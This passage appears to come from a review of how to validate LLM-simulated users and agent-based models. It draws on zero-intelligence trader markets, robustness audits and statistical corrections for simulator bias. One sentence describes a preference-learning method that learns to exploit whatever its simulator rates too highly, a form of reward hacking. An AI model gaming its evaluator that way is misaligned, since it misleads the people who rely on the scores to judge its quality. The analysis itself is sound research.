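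The experiments that Hewitt and colleagues simulated are also relevant, because comparing people's average reactions to two texts is much like comparing two chatbots. The simulations support claims about which of two methods people prefer when the difference is fairly large, as the human comparisons in *PRISM-X* and AlpacaFarm did. But every large study of this kind found exaggerated effects, so the simulations don't support claims about how large the difference is.

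Success in predicting votes or political opinions is less relevant, because a persona that names someone's party already contains most of what a model needs to guess their vote. A model can't tell from demographic facts whether someone prefers a short explanation to a long one. For predicting an individual's preferences, the studies by Park and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues suggest collecting information as similar as possible to the judgements the simulator has to predict. A few of a user's past choices between chatbot replies may be more useful than a long personality questionnaire.

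The economic games matter mainly for systems that bargain or cooperate with people, since an annotator comparing two replies has no money at stake and no opponent. The missing attraction and compromise effects could affect any test in which users choose from several replies. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of choosing one reply over another do not depend on which other replies are shown. Real people's choices sometimes violate this rule, so a simulated user without these effects will make a method that relies on Bradley–Terry look more accurate than it is.

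## What agent-based modelling has learned about validation

In an agent-based model, many simulated people share a world and react to each other, whereas simulated survey respondents mostly answer alone. Each simulated person follows a few rules, and the researcher looks for a pattern in the whole population that none of the rules specifies. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The grid usually separates into blocks of one group, even if every household would accept a mixed neighbourhood. Modellers have argued for decades about what such a result shows about real people, and their arguments apply equally to a synthetic human that compares clips or talks to a chatbot.

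### Many rules, one pattern

Schelling's rule produces segregation, but so would a rule that banks refuse mortgages to one group in certain districts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) note in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that critics faulted Schelling's model for ignoring explanations of the second kind. A map of a segregated city fits both rules, so reproducing the pattern shows only that a rule could have caused it. Anyone who wants to reduce segregation needs to know which rule did, because a ban on discriminatory lending would change the simulated city only if the lending rule produced it.

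*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. The sticks would give the same correct answers as a good student but would be useless for predicting the student's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about rewards and planners describes the same problem within a single person.

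### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, showed that a model can match human market results without revealing much about people. They ran markets with human traders, then replaced the humans with programs that named random prices. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes markets of 12 traders, in which buyers knew what each unit was worth to them and sellers knew what each unit cost them. Any trader could announce a price at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met an offer.

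The humans were business students. The programs picked prices at random from the whole numbers 1 to 200, all equally likely, and did not learn. One version could name any price in that range. The other had a budget limit, so it never bid more than a unit was worth to it or offered to sell below cost.

The score was allocative efficiency, which is traders' gains as a share of the largest gains possible. Across five sets of supply and demand conditions, markets of students and markets of budget-limited programs both scored close to 99%, and their prices converged on the level that economic theory predicts. When the programs had no budget limit, prices did not converge and efficiency was about 90%.

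How efficiency is calculated explains much of this. Suppose a unit is worth 100 to a buyer and costs a seller 60. At price p, the buyer gains 100 − p and the seller gains p − 60, so together they gain 40 whatever the price. Efficiency therefore depends on who trades, not how well they bargain. The budget limit also rules out any trade in which the unit is worth less to the buyer than it costs the seller.

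Gode and Sunder concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' intelligence. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that people bid at random. The students' profits showed a weak tendency to move closer to the theoretical profits from one trading day to the next, while the programs' profits did not, so memory or strategy probably made some difference. In a later lecture, *Importance of Being Intelligent* (2022), Sunder says that only some market outcomes are sensitive to traders' intelligence.

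Random traders also make a useful baseline. Even the unlimited ones reached 90%, so if a sophisticated simulated trader scored 99%, its sophistication would account for only nine points. Reply length is a similar baseline for *PRISM-X*, where it tracked the human ranking about as closely as GPT-4o's simulated users did.

### Holding back some of the data

The first remedy is to fit a model to one set of data and test it on another, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any data. Ladley describes a model of price bubbles in which random traders become less likely to be buyers as the session goes on. Its settings came from experiments with people. With fewer and fewer buyers, prices were almost certain to crash late in the session. A convincing test would use the same settings to predict the results of an experiment that wasn't used to choose them.

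One shopping simulation in Larooij and Törnberg's review did keep its test data separate. The researchers gave each agent part of a real customer's Amazon purchase history, then compared the agent's purchases with the rest of that history. This is a fair test of whether the agents can continue a shopping history. It is much weaker evidence of what the customers would buy if Amazon changed its recommendations, because they made the held-back purchases under the old recommendations. A new preference learning method is a similar change, so the best test data comes from people using a system that the simulator's builders had not seen.

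### Matching several patterns at several levels

Ecologists developed a second remedy for models of animals and plants. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) proposed building and testing a model against several observed patterns at once. In *Two new papers*, which announced the paper, co-author Railsback (2005) explained that the patterns help modellers decide how complex a model should be and test theories of how individuals behave.

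A wrong rule may match one pattern by luck but will rarely match several unrelated ones. If it had a one in five chance of matching each of four unrelated patterns, its chance of matching all four would be 1 in 625. But patterns at the same level are seldom unrelated. A simulated market with the right efficiency will probably have roughly the right number of trades too, so it is better to add a pattern in individual behaviour or in how behaviour changes over time.

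Ladley reports that in 1996 Cason and Friedman compared laboratory auctions with three models of a trader, one random, one partly rational and one fully rational. The random model explained the order of trades and the results of inexperienced traders well. The partly rational model explained the sequence of bids and offers well, and the fully rational model gave a better account of some effects in markets with unequal numbers of expert traders. None adequately explained how prices formed. A researcher who had looked only at the order of trades might have settled for the random model.

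Synthetic humans also need to be checked at more than one level, because a simulator can match people at one level and fail at another. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o matched people's overall ranking but not their individual favourites. Laidlaw and colleagues judged their simulated Minecraft players on both single actions and building speed.

### Building the model twice

A simulated result can also come from a programming mistake. According to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers who tried to replicate agent-based models almost never succeeded, and some published findings turned out to result from software bugs.

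In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tested whether two separately developed models could produce the same results, a process they called docking. They used Sugarscape, a general artificial society that Epstein and Axtell had built for other purposes, to try to reproduce the results of Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. In Axelrod's model, neighbours who already have something in common become more alike.

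Agent-based modellers have distinguished three degrees of agreement between models. Two models may produce identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions of results, or only the same relationships, such as one quantity rising with another. For preference learning, matching relationships might be enough to support a ranking of two methods, but a claim about the size of an improvement needs matching distributions.

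The builders of both models worked on the comparison together, so it is less independent than a rebuild by outsiders working from the published description. Agreement also shows only that the result follows from the rules, and both models may be wrong about people. With language models, agreement may not show even that, because two teams that prompt the same model are using nearly the same simulator.

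### Finding the assumption that matters

The last remedy is to vary the assumptions and see which ones the result depends on. For example, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced Gode and Sunder's results and found that they depended on a previously unnoticed detail of the market rules. In the original markets, every trade cancelled all standing bids and offers, so traders kept drawing new random prices.

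Even traders who bid foolishly can usually trade if they draw new prices enough times. For example, a buyer might value a unit at 100 while the seller's cost is 60. If each names one random price within budget, the bid meets the offer only about 6% of the time. If they draw new prices fifty times, the chance of a trade rises to 96%.

*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when traders can't redraw, the budget limit is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then increases efficiency sharply, although it slightly reduces efficiency when traders can redraw. The claim that traders' intelligence hardly matters therefore holds for one version of the auction, and nobody could have known this from how closely the random traders had matched the students.

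### What modellers still dispute

Economists often have only totals, such as a country's output over time, and no record of what each firm or household did. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, by Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), compares ways of testing a model with such limited data. Some modellers keep whichever rules reproduce the known facts about the totals. Others use data to narrow down the rules and settings before they look at the model's output. A third group builds a detailed model of one industry and tries to reproduce its history, but that history happened only once, so nobody can tell how much of it was luck. These approaches reflect a disagreement about whether a model's assumptions have to be realistic if its output is right.

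Moss (2008) rejected the comparison with econometrics as a general guide in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*. He preferred to have the people being modelled help build and check the model. They may notice a motive the modeller missed, but they can also be wrong about their own motives. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017) reported substantial advances in validation techniques in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*.

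Relying on totals is harder to justify in preference learning than in economics, where researchers can't rerun a recession. Preference learning researchers can recruit fifty people, record every choice and ask some of them again a week later.

### When the agents are language models

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models played interacting people. Human data was the main check on the simulation in 12 of them (34%) and a secondary check in four more. Some researchers compared simulated posts, and how fast information spread, with real data from Twitter or Reddit. Others used historical records of alliances and wars, or had the models play economic games that people had already played.

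Subjective judgement was the main form of validation in 22 studies and the only form in 15. Typically, the researchers, paid raters or another language model judged whether the behaviour was believable, or the researchers argued that it resembled a well-known social pattern. Most studies also reported only one run, although the same prompt can produce different behaviour each time.

One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts are uncertain. The review also left out simulations in which agents don't interact, such as Argyle and colleagues' silicon samples, so the 34% doesn't describe synthetic humans in general.

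Believability is a weak test partly because people judge it poorly. Untrained raters struggle to tell machine text from human text, while statistical comparisons find clear differences. The test also tends to measure the wrong thing. Researchers simulating how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network should check whether agents share and follow as people do, because convincing posts are little evidence of that. One of the reviewed studies compared agents with people on Reddit's herd effect, in which early votes influence later ones, and found it stronger among the agents.

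Repeated runs cost money. Larooij and Törnberg priced a simulation of 100 agents at $5 a run with the cheapest OpenAI model of June 2025. Trying ten values of each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With a better model at $100 a run, the same test would cost $100,000. (They say half a million, which doesn't follow from their own prices.)

Later researchers have made the demands for validation more specific. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) compares simulated users' behaviour with that of real users instead of assessing whether it seems plausible. Zhao and colleagues found that papers often present evidence about single agents as if it supported claims about the whole simulated society. Each agent may converse naturally while the group polarises for reasons that don't apply to people.

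In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied details that should not affect a simulation's results. Two language-model agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The prompt told each agent to be strategic and maximise its payoff. When the researchers changed this instruction from a paragraph to a bulleted list, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate fell by 76 percentage points. The format changed the cooperation rate by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had only small effects, so it is hard to guess in advance which details matter.

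Some sensitivity is legitimate. In a second simulation, Ye and colleagues changed which agents were connected, which ought to affect whether an echo chamber forms. Stability isn't proof of accuracy either, because DeepSeek's players may be consistently unlike people. The paper recommends stronger checks for stronger claims, with the strictest checks for simulations that guide policy. In October 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* still described validation methods for such simulations as "nascent". Its simulation limits the problem by letting language models make only strategic decisions, such as where to invest, while fixed rules run the market.

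### Questions to ask about any synthetic human

1. Would a much simpler stand-in have produced the same result? Candidates include random choice, always picking the longer reply, and the same language model without a persona.
2. Which human data influenced the rules, the training or the choice of prompt, and does the synthetic human also predict people and situations outside that data?
3. Which other human patterns does it reproduce, in single choices, in differences between people and in changes over time?
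4. Does a version that someone else built from the written description, preferably on a different language model, give the same ranking, and does it give the same effect size?
5. Which assumptions does the conclusion need, and does it survive changes that no person would notice, such as the layout of the prompt?
6. Is the evidence about the behaviour that the claim depends on? If the claim is that users will prefer one assistant, the evidence should include their choices between assistants, however natural the simulated messages sound.

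## How many real answers a simulated answer is worth

A language model can produce a thousand simulated answers for a few dollars, but producing more answers doesn't correct the simulator's faults. The error of a survey average keeps shrinking as more real people answer, whereas extra simulated answers reduce only the part of the error that comes from random variation.

### The limit set by bias

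Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question, but the simulator says yes 60% of the time. The average squared error of an estimate from n simulated answers is

squared error = bias² + variance / n

The bias is 0.2, so its square is 0.04. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share saying yes times the share saying no, or 0.24. Ten simulated answers give a squared error of 0.064, a thousand give 0.0402, and no number of answers gets it below 0.04. A random sample of real people has no bias, so its squared error is 0.24/n, which reaches 0.04 with six people. Unlimited simulated answers to this question are therefore worth

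variance / bias² = 0.24 / 0.04 = 6 people

A researcher who collected 10,000 simulated answers would report 60% with a one-point margin of error. That result looks far more precise than a poll of six people but is no more accurate.

The same calculation applies to win rates. If people choose a new chatbot's replies 50% of the time and the simulator chooses them 55% of the time, the simulator is worth 0.25/0.0025, or 100 human comparisons. At Lambert's lowest price, those would cost about $100. If the simulator's bias were two points instead of five, it would be worth 625 comparisons, and if it were ten points, 25.

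### Finding the number from old questions

Nobody knows the bias on a new question without asking people. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate the limit from similar questions that people have already answered. For 95% confidence, the method works as follows:

1. The simulator answers each old question many times.
2. For a given number k, the researcher uses the first k simulated answers to each question to build a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true human average. A constant C makes the interval wider than usual.
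3. The researcher counts how often the human average falls outside the interval.
4. The chosen k is the largest number for which this happens on at most 2.5% of questions, both at k and at every smaller number.
5. Dividing k by C gives the number of people the simulator is worth.

With few simulated answers, the interval is wide and usually contains the human average. As the number of simulated answers, k, grows, the interval narrows around the simulator's average and stops containing the human one. The limit in step 4 is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages come from samples. When an interval misses the true average, the sample average is about equally likely to fall above or below it, so the count may catch only half of the misses.

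Huang and colleagues explain the result by analogy to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In their analogy, a language model contains a small pool of real people, drawn at random, and each query returns the answer of one of them. A million queries would reveal exactly what those people think but would not add anyone else's answers. The method estimates the size of the pool.

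They tested eight language models. On 385 questions about Americans' opinions, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both ahead of the newer GPT-5 mini. The models also had to answer 412 school mathematics questions as pupils aged 11 to 14 would. On these, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer, perhaps because models that can do the mathematics are bad at reproducing children's mistakes.

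These numbers apply only to new questions of the same kind as the old ones. The opinion figures are also slightly harder to interpret because those answers were scores from −1 to 1, and the proof that the method recovers a number of people covers only yes-or-no answers.

### Sixteen simulators and one small poll

Newer models have given broadly similar results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the variance-over-squared-error formula to sixteen language models, averaging over many questions. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth between 6 and 23 people. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, they were worth between 7 and 49, probably because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. For comparison, reusing another population's real answer to the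 same question was worth 10 people.

Huang and colleagues' formula gives about half as many people as this one on the same older surveys, because it has to hold for nearly all questions, not just on average. The difference matters because the error is concentrated in a few questions. For the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, the worst tenth of questions caused half of the squared error.

Combining the sixteen models was worth 25 people, barely more than the 23 for the best model alone. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have been worth 207. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between simulators is weak evidence that either is right.

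A simulator can still add to a human sample. If its prediction is worth r real answers, a researcher with n real answers can average them with the prediction, counting it as r answers. The average is then worth n + r answers. Bang and colleagues tested this on surveys they had not used to set the weights. Adding the simulator's prediction made 20 real answers worth 43, and 100 worth 123. The benefit is large for a pilot study but negligible for a study of a thousand people.

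All of these figures concern averages over a population. For predictions about individuals, Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, estimate how much human data an ordinary machine learning method would need to predict as well as a language model. In an American household survey, it would need about 20 observations for hourly wages and 600 for whether someone owned a home. The number of real answers a simulator is worth therefore depends on what it is predicting, even within one survey.

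### Why an order can be right when the numbers are wrong

A team comparing two methods needs the gap between them more than it needs either win rate. If the simulator's bias is b_A for method A and b_B for method B, then

simulated gap = true gap + (b_A − b_B)

Suppose that people prefer A to a reference chatbot 60% of the time and B 55% of the time. If a simulator adds ten points to each figure, it reports 70% and 65%. Both are far too high, but the five-point gap is correct. If it adds twelve points to A and eight to B, it reports 72% and 63%. The gap has nearly doubled, but A still leads. If it adds six to A and twelve to B, it reports 66% and 67%, and the order reverses.

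A simulation ranks two methods correctly whenever the true gap between them is larger than the difference between their biases. It gets the size of the gap right only if the biases are equal. This is why rankings carry over from simulations to people better than gap sizes do, and why large gaps carry over better than small ones.

A simulator can also be worth far more human comparisons for estimating the gap between two methods' win rates than for estimating a single win rate. Suppose it overstates method A's win rate by five points and method B's by three, with both near 50%. For A's win rate, it is worth only 100 human comparisons. Its estimate of the gap is off by two points, and matching that accuracy would take about 1,250 human comparisons for each method (0.5/0.0004, because the variances of the two win rates add up).

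Bang and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in polls. When they asked Claude Fable 5.2 directly for the opinions of a subgroup, such as women or young voters, its answers were worth answers from 27 real members of that group. When they instead took the simulated difference between the subgroup and the whole population and added it to the real result for the population, the estimate was worth answers from 116. The models' errors for subgroups and for the population had correlations of 0.68 to 0.89, so subtracting one from the other removed most of the error.

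When two errors have equal size and correlation ρ, subtracting one from the other multiplies the simulator's worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)). This factor is 2.5 when ρ is 0.8 and 1 when ρ is 0.5. Below 0.5, subtraction reduces the simulator's worth. Two versions of the same chatbot probably have strongly correlated biases because they behave alike in most ways, but two very different systems may not.

Biases are most clearly unequal when one method has trained on the simulator. That method has learned to exploit whatever the simulator rates too highly and its rival has not, so b_A is large and b_B is small. This probably helps explain why the 20-point gain that Suh and colleagues measured with the role-player used in training did not appear with people. Biases also differ when one method writes longer or more flattering replies and the simulator rates these higher than people do, or when a judge favours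 answers from its own model family.

### How little a correlation over four methods proves

Researchers often justify using a simulator by showing that its scores for several methods correlate with people's scores. This is weak evidence when there are only a few methods, because a random order matches the human one 17% of the time with three methods, 4% with four and under 1% with five.

A guess at the order is more likely to be right if some of the comparisons are easy, as several behind AlpacaFarm's 0.98 were. If anyone could have predicted that two trained models would beat two untrained ones, only four of the 24 possible orders remain plausible, and a guess among them is right 25% of the time. If the team cares only about which trained model is better, only one comparison matters, and a guess is right 50% of the time.

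A correlation can stay high even when the simulator gets the best method wrong. If a simulator swaps the top two of four methods and orders the rest correctly, the rank correlation is still 0.8. An ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, can be even higher. In *PRISM-X*, it was 0.99 for a simulation that swapped the top two models.

A better test would include many methods that score similarly with people. It would report how often the simulator picks the better method in a pair, grouped by the gap between the two methods' human scores. If the simulator were right on 95% of pairs that are ten points apart and 55% of pairs that are two points apart, a team would know which simulated results to trust.

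### Correcting a simulator with some human answers

Instead of deciding whether to trust a simulator, researchers can use a small human sample to remove its bias. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat simulated answers as "potentially informative observations" and people's answers as the gold standard. They use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average, the estimate is

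human average − λ × (simulated average on the same items − simulated average on all the other items)

where λ sets how much the simulator counts.

Suppose people judge 200 pairs of replies and prefer the new chatbot in 52% of them. The simulator picks it in 58% of the same 200 pairs and in 60% of another 10,000, which suggests that the 200 pairs were slightly unfavourable to the new chatbot. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 52 − 0.5 × (58 − 60), or 53%. The simulator's six-point bias does not affect the estimate, because it is in both simulated averages and the subtraction removes it.

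What matters now is how well simulated answers track human ones from item to item. When simulated answers are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is

(H − 2λC + λ²S) / n

where H and S are the variances of the human and simulated answers, C is their covariance (how much they rise and fall together), and n is the number of human answers. The best choice of λ is C/S, which leaves a variance of H(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated answers. The human sample is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) times its actual size.

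For pairwise choices, if people and the simulator both pick each option half the time, ρ is twice their agreement rate, minus one.

| Agreement between simulator and person | ρ | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% |
| 65% | 0.3 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 85% | 0.7 | 96% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 426% |

The gains are small at realistic levels of agreement. In AlpacaFarm, a person agreed with the majority of other people only 66% of the time, so 85% agreement is probably unattainable for ordinary comparisons of chatbot replies. Published gains have also been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. Another team gained up to 14% on two large surveys.

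The method also assumes that the items people judge come from the same population as those only the simulator judges, or that the researcher knows how to reweight them. The simulator must not have been trained on the study's human answers. There must also be enough human answers to estimate the bias reliably, and Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has that many still needs the simulator. With 500 human comparisons and a ρ of 0.3, the simulator adds the equivalent of about 50 more, which would cost $50 at Lambert's lowest price. The case for using a simulator is stronger when each human answer comes from a doctor or takes an hour.

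In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) describe two ways a correction can fail. First, it may fix the overall figure but make some groups' figures worse. In one study they cite, correcting the population average increased the bias for women by 58.5%, while reducing it for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7%. Second, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. When Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which the decision to respond depended on the answer, the 95% confidence intervals from their own correction method almost never contained the true value. A chatbot developer who relies on voluntary ratings could easily have this second problem, because annoyed users may be more likely to rate a reply.

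### Why resemblance is not enough

Many researchers skip the correction. They show that a simulator resembles people on some tasks, then use it without human answers on related ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that no amount of resemblance can justify this when the aim is to confirm a result, because resemblance leaves two conditions unproven.

One is that the model's training data did not include the tasks researchers tested it on, or similar ones. The developers of the most capable models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check.

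The other condition is that the simulator's errors are unrelated to what the study compares. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose that people prefer a new chatbot in 50 of 100 pairs, and a simulator agrees with them on 90. If all ten errors favor a longer reply from the new chatbot, the simulated win rate is 60%. The simulator is then worth only 25 human comparisons. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar result from Egami and colleagues, in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

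Researchers could confirm that a simulator's errors are harmless only by collecting human answers for the comparison they care about, and they could then use those answers to correct the simulator. This argument seems right for confirmatory studies. Resemblance still matters, because a simulator that tracks people more closely has a higher ρ and brings a larger gain after correction.

### Using a simulator to explore

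A simulation can meet a lower standard when it only helps researchers decide what to test on people. Hullman and colleagues describe this as a search problem in which many designs are possible, few work, and small human pilot studies are too noisy to find the ones that do.

Even a poor simulator can help with such a search. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a chatbot whose true win rates have a standard deviation of two points, while the simulator's biases vary between versions with a standard deviation of four. Picking the version with the highest simulated score would gain about 1.7 points on average over picking one at random. The best of the 20 would be about 3.7 points above average, so this method would achieve a little under half of the possible gain without any human participants. Testing the top five versions with people would achieve more of it.

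Hullman and colleagues warn that small effects limit this approach. In one set of simulated social experiments, a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. They also point out that simulated rankings are coarser than they look, and nobody can say by how much until laboratories routinely publish them alongside the human results.

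*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 language models as survey respondents, similarly recommends simulated respondents for finding the likely direction of an effect in a pilot study, but not for replacing human participants or calculating how many a study needs. On the audit's overall measure of quality, the best language model scored 0.81, a conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents scored 0.82, and the same people's real answers scored 0.89.

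### When to give up on a simulator

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, is more optimistic about replacing people. Yang argues that a well-calibrated language model can match the best possible error in predicting average responses, provided that its training data represent the target population and several other assumptions hold. The paper also gives explicit stopping rules. Researchers first collect at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers to the same prompts, then abandon the simulator if

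- its bias is at least as large as the effect they want to detect,
- its answers vary more than ten times as much as people's, measured by variance, or
- human checkers match more than 5% of the prompts to the wrong experimental condition.

Fixing such rules in advance is a good idea, because a team that has spent weeks on a simulator will be reluctant to drop it. But these rules would miss some serious faults. The first rule averages bias over conditions, so a simulator that overstates method A by four points and understates B by four would pass with zero bias, even though it gets the gap between them wrong by eight points. The rule would also reject some simulators that get the gap right, such as one that overstates both methods by ten points in a test for a five-point effect. For comparing methods, it would be better to apply the rule to the difference between the two biases.

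The second rule detects simulated answers that vary too much, but language models' answers usually vary too little. A simulator that always gave the same answer would pass, and Yang's formula for the number of simulated answers would give a smaller number.

Five hundred pairs may also be too few. If people and the simulator disagree on 35% of comparisons, the margin of error on the bias is about five points, so the test can't show that the bias is smaller than a five-point effect. Yang's protocol ends by checking the simulated effect against a human study of the usual size. This is a sensible safeguard, but with it the simulator saves no human answers until a team reuses it.

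Tigre and Souto are stricter about what passing a check means. They sort each proposed use of a simulator into "trust", "correct" or "walk away", deciding separately for each question and group. Their diagnostic checks can rule a simulator out, but "trust" also requires human answers to the same question that weren't used to build or tune the simulator. In one dataset of digital twins, they found no failure in overall answers about pricing, but the twins did not meet the standard for particular subgroups or for behavioural tasks.
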